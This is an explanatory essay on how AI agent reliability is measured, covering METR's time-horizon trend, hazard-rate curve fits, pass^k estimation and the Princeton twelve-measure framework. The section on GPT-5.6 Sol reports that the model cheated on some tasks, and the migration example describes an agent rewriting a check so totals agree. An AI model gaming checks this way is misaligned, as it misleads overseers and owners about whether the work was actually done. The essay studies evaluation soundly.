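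Part of the apparent acceleration came from changes to the tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, revised 53 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. As a result, the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so give a slightly different trend.

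The March correction should affect the trend less. Reducing the latest horizon by 20% removes only about a third of a doubling, so the corrected doubling times would be slightly longer than those in the table.

Errors in the human times mostly cancel out when the question is growth. If every task really took people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and the doubling time would be wrong too, but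 this possible bias remains untested.

Another problem is that doubling the human time may not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Marcus rejected human time as a scale of difficulty soon after METR introduced it in 2025. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured the mismatch on the 228 tasks with 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. A model can therefore progress from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

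This may explain some of the speed-up since 2024, because models crossed the easy stretch in that period, but it can't explain all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past 30 minutes in February 2025, and the best horizon still grew from one hour to more than five in the next nine months, doubling about every 113 days. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January 2026 prediction that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. She had joined METR by then, and she warned against taking the 12 hours literally.

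### Why the newest values are so uncertain

METR can locate an agent's limit only if its suite contains tasks the agent fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper bound. The interval for Opus 4.6 therefore runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR now warns that all measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, including the one for Claude Mythos Preview.

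The long tasks also have the least certain lengths. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the rest are estimates. When METR compared estimates with later measurements, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours might take four. The longest tasks on any such list are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, since some are at the top only because their lengths were overestimated. METR's rough correction for this lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

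ErnestScribbler found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who gave up would have needed longer. Nobody has yet combined the two corrections, so it isn't clear whether together they would raise or lower the horizons.

Because of the curve's shape, a model's estimated 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. A curve with a single slope can only fit these failures by becoming shallower everywhere, which also raises its predicted success rate on very long tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to passes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Other reasonable curves lower the 50%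 horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

A few tasks can affect the estimated horizon as much as the choice of curve does. The instructions and solutions for 34 tasks are public, so they might have been in a model's training data. When METR left these tasks out, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from removing RE-Bench tasks. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the success rate had risen from 0% to 100% on one of these tasks and from 25% to 100% on another.

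Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model also does well on other optimisation problems, so its RE-Bench scores may well be genuine. Even if they are, a handful of tasks of a kind that suits the model account for almost five hours of its horizon. If METR uses only the private tasks and also corrects for noise in the human times, the horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes.

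Most of these alternatives fall within the published interval, and METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis. But the alternatives suggest that 12 hours is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle. Even at 5 hours 20 minutes, Opus 4.6's figure would be roughly 90 times GPT-4's, which was 3.5 minutes three years earlier.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheats

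In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers, because the model cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert reports the results:

| How the cheating runs count | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, which equals 20 months of growth if the horizon doubles every 131 days. Both higher values are also far longer than the longest task in the suite, so they depend on a part of the curve where there are no tasks to test it.

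Counting cheats as failures comes closest to what the owner of a migration needs to know, because an agent that gets the totals in stage 8 to agree by rewriting the check hasn't moved the records correctly. But the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours may understate what the model could do, since it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if cheating had been impossible. Leaving out the runs where it cheated probably makes the estimate too high, since the remaining runs are the easier ones if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck.

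The episode also makes models harder to compare. The growth from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 is meaningful only if a pass reflects the same kind of work for each model, so the comparison now depends on reviewers catching cheats at least as well as before, even though longer runs give them more to read.

### How far the tasks resemble dependent work

METR's longer tasks test whether agents can complete steps that depend on each other, because the tasks don't split into independent pieces and a run gets no credit for a good start if the final result fails. A rising horizon is therefore evidence that agents can finish longer chains of dependent work. The evidence is indirect, because human time reflects difficulty as well as length. A person might spend eight hours on one obscure bug or on 200 routine edits that build on each other, and both count as equally long. METR calls human time a very imperfect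 proxy for how difficult a task is for a model.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. He bases much of his case on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every METR task, which leaves little room for judgement about what a good result would be. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to use a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalise a single mistake.

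The migration differs from METR's tasks on most of these points. One wrong command in stage 7 can destroy the backup. The copying in stage 9 has to keep up with changes staff are still making to records, and in stage 11 someone in finance must decide which differences between invoices are acceptable. Lee adds that tasks at work are often connected to other tasks and that their goals may change along the way. If the company decides in stage 8 to keep its duplicate records after all, the agent has to work out which of its earlier decisions still stand. Self-contained tasks with fixed instructions don't test this.

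METR concedes most of this. It says it keeps tasks self-contained to be fair to both people and agents, since neither knows the project beforehand. It also says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, that agents did worse on the messier ones even in its original study, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. Agents' results also drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

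Witkin's other main complaint is that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR describes the people it hires as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they are not typical. But ErnestScribbler's calculation shows that an unrepresentative sample would mainly distort the horizons, not the doubling time, unless the bias differs between short and long tasks.

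Witkin is right that nobody can convert a time horizon into a share of jobs, but he goes too far with his broader claim that it is hard to identify anything of substance that the benchmark measures. On any reasonable analysis, the same method gives GPT-4 a horizon of a few minutes and Opus 4.6 a horizon of several hours, and a company that tried both on a long software task would surely notice the difference.

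### Growth in other kinds of work

METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but the horizons themselves were very different in length. It expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of a few minutes elsewhere.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports a further round of METR's measurements. These include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. Asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's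 staff considered useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models on code and mathematics by checking the answers automatically, but automatic checking is much harder for a task such as choosing a research direction.

METR's trend can also be compared with AI companies' records of their own research, which support it less. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusts it for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend using a general index of AI capability would give lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively.

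Some of that gap arises because METR's human times are for capable people who are new to the project. Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave a three- or fourfold gap, which messy requests and unclear goals could plausibly explain.

Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. The company's figures for longer tasks look better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents thus did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months.

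The two findings are consistent if agents are improving faster on long tasks than they are eliminating failures on short ones. Another possible explanation is that researchers give agents different tasks as they come to trust them more. Success rates do vary by task. At OpenAI, for example, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model, but only 35% at launching it and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

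## How long a task can an agent finish at high reliability?

An agent working at its 50% horizon fails about half the time, which is too often for work such as handling a company's customer records. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) says that some tasks, such as those whose results are hard to verify, need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating. A 99% horizon would be more useful for such work, but nobody has measured one. Analysts can only estimate it by extending a curve fitted to much lower success rates. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the estimates range from ten minutes to less than one minute, depending on the curve.

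### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed the simplest curve in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). It assumes a constant hazard rate, which means that an agent that hasn't failed yet always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of the task, as measured in human working time. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

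S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon then works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a 12-hour horizon completes half of 12-hour tasks, a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks.

Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. The calculation is the same as for dependent steps, except that length is measured in minutes of human work instead of steps. The subtasks don't have to be equally long, because his model gives the same chance of success whether an hour's work is counted as one task or as six ten-minute tasks. It also explains why an agent that can do one day's work may not manage two. If the agent has a 50% chance of finishing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

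Under a constant hazard, the horizon at any success rate p is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon:

Horizon at p = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. If horizons double every seven months, as METR estimated at the time, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

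Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. That ratio of 0.25 differs from the predicted 0.32 by an amount within the noise. The curve was a worse fit for the people who attempted METR's tasks. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%.

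### Hamilton's reanalysis

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on:

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and the shape κ sets how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant when κ = 1. It rises when κ is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls when κ is below 1, as the risk of death does after infancy. At κ = 0.6, the hazard eight hours into a task is 44% of the hazard one hour in.

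Every model had a shape below 1. Leading models had shapes between 0.6 and 0.9, compared with about 0.37 for METR's human participants. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but their shape was no closer to the human value. Hamilton suggests that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, whereas models keep making random errors throughout.

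Ord changed his mind within two weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he points out that a curve with an extra parameter will always fit better, so the fit alone proves little. He was convinced because every AI model had a shape parameter significantly below 1. If hazard rates do decline during a task, agents succeed more often than he first predicted on tasks beyond their 50% horizon, and less often on shorter ones.

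Ord's and Hamilton's summaries don't quite match. Ord puts the Weibull shape parameter for agents at about 0.6, the bottom of Hamilton's range for leading models. Ord also writes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter than METR's curve does. Hamilton writes that the Weibull horizon is 10 times shorter "at 99.9% success" and then that it is 100 times shorter at 99.9%. One of those percentages must be a misprint. The first was presumably meant to be 99%, but Hamilton's factor of 10 would still be half of Ord's 20.

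### Ten minutes or 37 seconds

The table extends five curves from the same 50% horizon of 12 hours. The log-logistic curve is the one that METR fits.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 10 min |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 3 h | 1 h 20 min | 7 min |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 3 h 24 min | 1 h 29 min | 6.5 min |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1 h 49 min | 31 min | 37 seconds |
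| Log-logistic, slope 0.6 | 1 h 11 min | 18 min | 20 seconds |

The steepness of the curve matters more here than its type. The 99% horizon changes by a factor of ten from one end of Hamilton's range to the other, so the disagreement over whether agents are "about 0.6" is important.

The last row is roughly METR's published curve for Claude Opus 4.6. Its 99% horizon of 20 seconds shouldn't be taken at face value, because the curve is so shallow partly due to the model's occasional failures at very easy tasks. When METR (2026) counted those failures as passes, the new 50% and 80% horizons implied a 99% horizon of about four minutes, about 12 times the original, even though the results on tasks longer than 15 minutes had not changed.

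METR's data don't show which curve is right because the curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success, where the data are most informative. Of the 14 language models Hamilton compared, the Weibull curve fitted seven better and METR's logistic curve fitted the other seven better. METR tested the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results. The Weibull and most of the logistic versions did about equally well, and a logistic curve with a single slope for all models predicted best. The data therefore barely support a separate slope for each model, let alone an estimate of how long a task each can finish at 99% reliability.

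Testing an agent on easy tasks could show which curve fits best, but it would take many tasks. On one-minute tasks, an agent with a 12-hour horizon should fail 0.10% of the time under constant hazard, 0.14% under the log-logistic curve of slope 1, and 1.3% under the Weibull curve of shape 0.6. A few hundred tasks would probably be enough to distinguish the Weibull curve from the other two. Distinguishing constant hazard from the log-logistic curve would take more than 30,000, by a standard sample-size calculation. Hamilton estimates that at failure rates of around 0.01%, a test would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent of each other.

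Measuring a 99% horizon directly is easier than choosing between curves, but METR thinks it would still take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so a perfect score on fewer would be weak evidence of 99% reliability. METR's whole suite has fewer than 300 tasks. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken or wrongly marked, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

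These are METR's main reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people doing them. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends are very similar. This expectation is reasonable if agents improve by cutting their hazard by the same factor at every point in a task, since all horizons would then lengthen by the same proportion. But the 80% horizon is not independent evidence for it, because METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same two-parameter curve. Better results on very hard tasks can even lower the 80% figure.

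### Why a falling hazard may not mean a safer run

Hamilton describes the shapes below 1 as reassuring, because they suggest that models get better over time instead of accumulating errors. If that were true of the migration, the administrator could watch the first few stages closely and then relax. But METR's curve compares tasks of different lengths rather than following one task from beginning to end, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard by itself.

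Suppose half of a company's tasks have a constant hazard of 0.05 per hour and the other half have a constant hazard of 1.0. At the start, the average hazard is 0.53. After two hours, the agent is still on course in 90% of the easy tasks but only 14% of the hard ones. Easy tasks now make up 87% of the tasks still on course, so the average hazard among these has fallen to 0.17, even though the hazard of each task is unchanged.

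Ord (2023) had already described this kind of selection in *The Lindy Effect* for things such as books. A book that has been in print for centuries probably had lasting appeal from the start. He showed that such selection can hide even a hazard that rises over time. In a footnote to his 2025 essay, he warned that the same could happen with agents, since some tasks are probably easier per minute than others.

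*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that tasks that each have a constant hazard can together produce any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, or any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less. Tasks with rising hazards can do the same. If all tasks share one shape and differ only in difficulty, a fitted shape of 0.6 therefore means only that the shape within each task is at least 0.6. The same limit applies to Hamilton's human shape of 0.37. Ord noted that METR's human curve also pools people of different ability, which would flatten it even if each person had a constant hazard.

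The mix of easy and hard tasks seems substantial, since GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. If every one of those tasks had been a coin toss, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time. GPT-5's 50% success rate therefore came largely from differences between tasks, and a falling hazard is least informative about any single run when tasks differ this way.

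Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If each task has a constant hazard, two runs at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run at a two-hour task, whatever the mixture of difficulties. If the hazard falls within tasks, both runs should succeed as often as one run at a task longer than two hours, and if it rises, as often as one run at a task shorter than two hours. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model for which the 95% interval indicated a falling hazard. When Zhao compared runs launched at different times, the interval indicated a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models on METR's original suite. Results on the newer suite are less clear. Three of the five models that allowed this comparison showed a rising hazard, but none of the ten strongest models showed one when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

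Zhao's result assumes that the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length and that a long task is like a short one that continues. Neither assumption can be checked with METR's data. If long tasks are harder from the first minute, the test would also show a rising hazard.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, gives some reason to suspect this. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Errors that build up late in a run can't explain these early failures. The paper concludes that success falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict. This was true of one model, Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 22% of long tasks against a predicted 33%. But average success across the ten models fell more slowly than predicted, from 76% on short tasks to about 51% on tasks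 roughly four times as long, against a prediction of 34%.

There is therefore no good evidence that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. If it has worked for a while without an apparent failure, that can still be evidence that it can do the task, but only if somebody would have noticed a failure. In the migration, nobody would notice the wrongly mapped tax field until stage 11.

### Comparison with people

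Some critics think measuring agents at a fixed success rate makes them look worse than they are, because people also fail long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task at which a model is more reliable than METR's human participants. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon took 6.8 months to double over the same period. The post projects that models will match people on tasks of any length in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty.

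The objection has some force. Ord reads METR's graph as showing that the participants' own 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, shorter than GPT-5's. METR also cites research suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. A person might therefore barely meet a 99% standard on the simplest work, and a company that demands it of an agent should ask whether its own staff meet it.

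However, the measure depends on how hard the participants tried and what stopped them, and METR says they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The curve fitted to the participants' results also gives absurd values at high success rates. With a 50% horizon of an hour and a half and Hamilton's shape parameter of 0.37, a skilled professional's 99% horizon would be about 0.06 seconds. The measure is also unstable because it is the point where two curves cross, and when the curves are nearly parallel, a small change moves that point enormously. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon came out at 444 billion minutes, but fell to 36 minutes when people were assumed to be able to do 50% of the hardest tasks instead of 22%.

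Comparing an agent with people helps a company choose between the agent and a specialist for the migration, if both work under the same conditions and the company accounts for the damage their failures cause. The comparison doesn't show whether either is reliable enough to work without a backup, because that depends on how much damage an uncaught error would do, regardless of how often people fail.

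## How do repeated runs tell reliability from occasional success?

Suppose two agents each complete 80% of 100 tasks on average. The steady agent completes the same 80 every time and always fails the other 20. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of completing each task, so it fails different tasks each time. Running each task once gives both agents about the same score, but repeated runs can show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time.

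Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
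| Pass^5 | 80% | 33% |

The steady agent is easier to deploy for most work. If trial runs show what its failures have in common, a company can plan for them, as it could with the agent that failed only on foreign addresses. With the erratic agent, somebody has to check all 100 results to find about 20 bad ones.

The erratic agent is better if checking is easy and a failed attempt has no lasting effects. Its owner can rerun each failure until it passes, which takes about 125 attempts in total, whereas the steady agent never completes its last 20 tasks. In the migration, the erratic agent suits drafting conversion rules, as long as a test catches the bad drafts, but not switching billing to the new database, because a second attempt starts from whatever state the first one left. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long, dependent software workflows, favours pass^k for the same reason: an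 agent whose actions have side effects can't retry without consequences.

### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

Agents are steady on some tasks and erratic on others, so an average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass^k. *Beyond pass@1* gives an example from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the benchmark's retail tasks, and in all eight attempts (pass^8) 25% of the time. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been only 2%.

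*WRIT* (2026) gives the usual way to estimate pass^k, which it credits to τ-bench. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs, drawn from the runs made at a task, that contain only successes. For example, five runs form ten pairs. If four of the runs succeeded, six of the pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed success rate of 80% would give 64%, but that method overestimates pass^2 on average.

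This error can be large when k is large. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 tasks, or 8.7%, but the paper reports a pass^20 of 11.75%. The reported figure is higher because the paper raises each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes counts as 36% of a pass instead of zero.

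Many published scores come from a single saved run of each task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated such runs and found that 24 tasks passed at least once in five attempts, but only 12 passed all five times. Average scores barely changed because lower scores on some repeated tasks offset higher scores on others.

### Twelve measures

Pass^k measures whether an agent can repeat a success, but not whether it still works under changed conditions or can detect its own errors. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton proposed twelve measures that cover these questions too. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

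| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in the proportions of each type of action |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Steadiness of cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with tool failures, divided by the normal rate |
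| | Environment | Success rate with changed data formats and field names, divided by the normal rate |
| | Prompt | Success rate with reworded instructions, divided by the normal rate |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
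| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, counting only tasks with one |

On outcome consistency, the steady agent scores 1, the erratic agent scores 0.36, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the measure is meant to be separate from capability. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash was perfectly consistent but useless on 18 tasks in one part of *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, because it failed all three attempts at each task.

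However, outcome consistency still depends partly on capability. If a model's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its score falls from 0.64 to 0, then rises again with any further improvement. A flat trend in consistency may therefore partly reflect models that have started to solve tasks they used to fail every time. The formula also overstates the consistency of erratic agents when there are few runs. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average, and the coin-tosser 0.20.

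Calibration measures whether an agent that claims 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. To calculate it, a tester groups the runs by stated confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its success rate, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

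Suppose the migration agent maps 100 fields, gets 80 right, and reports 80% confidence in every map. Its calibration is perfect, but the administrator can't tell from the scores which 20 maps to correct. Another agent reports 60% confidence in each of its 80 correct maps and 50% in each of its 20 wrong ones. Its calibration is poor because it understates how often it is right, but the administrator can find every mistake by checking the 20 maps with the lowest confidence. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration when the administrator is choosing which maps to check.

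Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless use the Brier score alone as their overall score for predictability. It combines calibration and discrimination, but it rates the agent with uninformative confidence higher (0.84) than the agent whose confidence identifies every mistake (0.82). It also rises with accuracy, so an agent that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence scores 0.95, even though its confidence doesn't identify any of its errors.

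The overall reliability score is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and excludes safety. The separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity, so it can be high even if an agent occasionally causes a disaster. An agent that deletes the only copy of the customer records in one run out of 100, and otherwise breaks no rules, would score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a limit that a good score elsewhere can't offset. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) goes further by keeping all the measures separate and having the tester set minimum results before the runs begin.

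Keeping the measures separate seems wise, since the weights in the overall score are hard to defend. Outcome consistency, probably the measure most buyers care about, makes up one ninth of the score, the same share as the steadiness of costs. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the choice of measures is subjective and say that users can change the weights. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan add that they settled the list of measures before running any experiments, so that their expectations about the results couldn't influence the choice.

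Another objection is that an agent's path shouldn't matter if the result is right. Rabanser and colleagues reply that varied paths make work harder to audit and undo. They agree, though, that variety can help an agent get around obstacles, and they let users leave these measures out. In the migration, the order of actions matters little while the agent lists fields, but a great deal once it starts backing up and deleting data.

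### What the Princeton experiment found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that need web browsing and files, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench (the other 24 had errors in their answers or instructions). Every agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions with typing errors and abbreviations, made tools fail, or changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

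Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Outcome consistency was low across all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The blog post gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, but those numbers are from an earlier draft, and readers later found a mistake in that draft's formula. Agents tended to choose a similar mix of actions on each run but in a different order.

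*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in two other agents. When the agents fetched a software problem from a simulated issue tracker, the similarity between runs was 0.93 and 0.97 for the mix of actions, but 0.55 and 0.58 for their order. The gap may partly come from the measures, since an agent with only a few tools will use them in similar proportions almost whatever it does. An agent that does everything through a command line would have a perfectly consistent mix even if it typed completely different commands in each run.

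In the robustness tests, most models coped well with tool failures and changed formats but varied widely in how they handled reworded instructions. The tool failure test was mild, though. The testing software triggered a fault in 20% of calls, but according to the published code it automatically retried each failed call up to three times, so only about 2% of calls would have returned an error to the agent.

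The format changes were mild too. Raj and colleagues found that their agents gave fairly consistent results after rewording, but much less consistent ones after some changes to the environment. When they told one agent to produce XML instead of JSON (both common data formats), its success rate fell to 0.1% because it wrote invalid XML. A high robustness score therefore applies only to the kinds of change tested.

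Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination also improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Discrimination on τ-bench had been very poor at first, and for most models, setting aside the least confident answers still worked no better than setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. A company could hardly use most of these agents' confidence to decide which customer requests to review.

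Recent models also broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation, and severe violations were rare. These findings depend on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which judged the records of the runs. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge has its own reliability problems, and they plan to validate the safety measures against human judgement.

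They also used only one harness per benchmark and set the models' randomness to zero where possible, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. The τ-bench sample was also small, at 26 tasks. If a steady agent solves about 80% of such tasks, a sample that size has a standard error of about eight percentage points, however often each task is repeated. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates this uncertainty from the variation between runs of the same task. Extra runs help measure that variation, but finding out how well the result applies to other tasks requires testing more of them.

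### Do longer tasks make agents less reliable?

The Princeton experiment gives little direct evidence about long work, since the agents had five minutes for a τ-bench task and ten for a GAIA task. *Beyond pass@1* covers a wider range, from tasks that take people under five minutes to tasks that take over two hours. Its 396 tasks include software engineering, web research and document processing. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses. The paper proposes four measures:

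- **Reliability decay curve:** how pass^k falls as tasks get longer.
- **Variance amplification factor:** how much more success varies on longer tasks than on shorter ones.
- **Graceful degradation score:** the share of subtasks that the agent completes, weighted by importance.
- **Meltdown onset point:** the first step at which the agent's use of tools becomes disordered.

Although the decay curve is defined by pass^k, the published curves show average success in single attempts. They show that agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but not whether repeated runs are less consistent. They are still useful for choosing a model. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B both solved about 75% of the shortest tasks, but Llama solved 55% of the longest ones and Qwen only 34%.

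The graceful degradation score is more informative because it gives credit for unfinished work. In software engineering, it fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some of the document tasks take people 45 to 60 minutes but have a short intrinsic horizon, needing only four to eight tool calls. Automatic checks decide most of these scores, which makes them fairly trustworthy. But the researchers chose the subtask weights themselves, and partial credit can mislead in interdependent work. For example, a migration with one wrongly mapped tax field would still earn nearly full marks.

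The variance amplification factor adds little information beyond the success rates. Results vary most between runs when an agent succeeds half the time, so the factor is high when a strong model falls from 94% towards 50% as tasks get longer, and low when a weak model falls from 18% towards zero. Calculating it from the success rates alone gives about 2.4 for MiniMax M2.5 and 0.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, close to the published 2.6 and 0.26. The paper calls a high factor a sign of capability and advises users to prefer models that combine one with good results on long tasks. But a model that solved 94% of both short and long tasks would be a better choice than one that fell towards 50%, even though its factor would be only 1.

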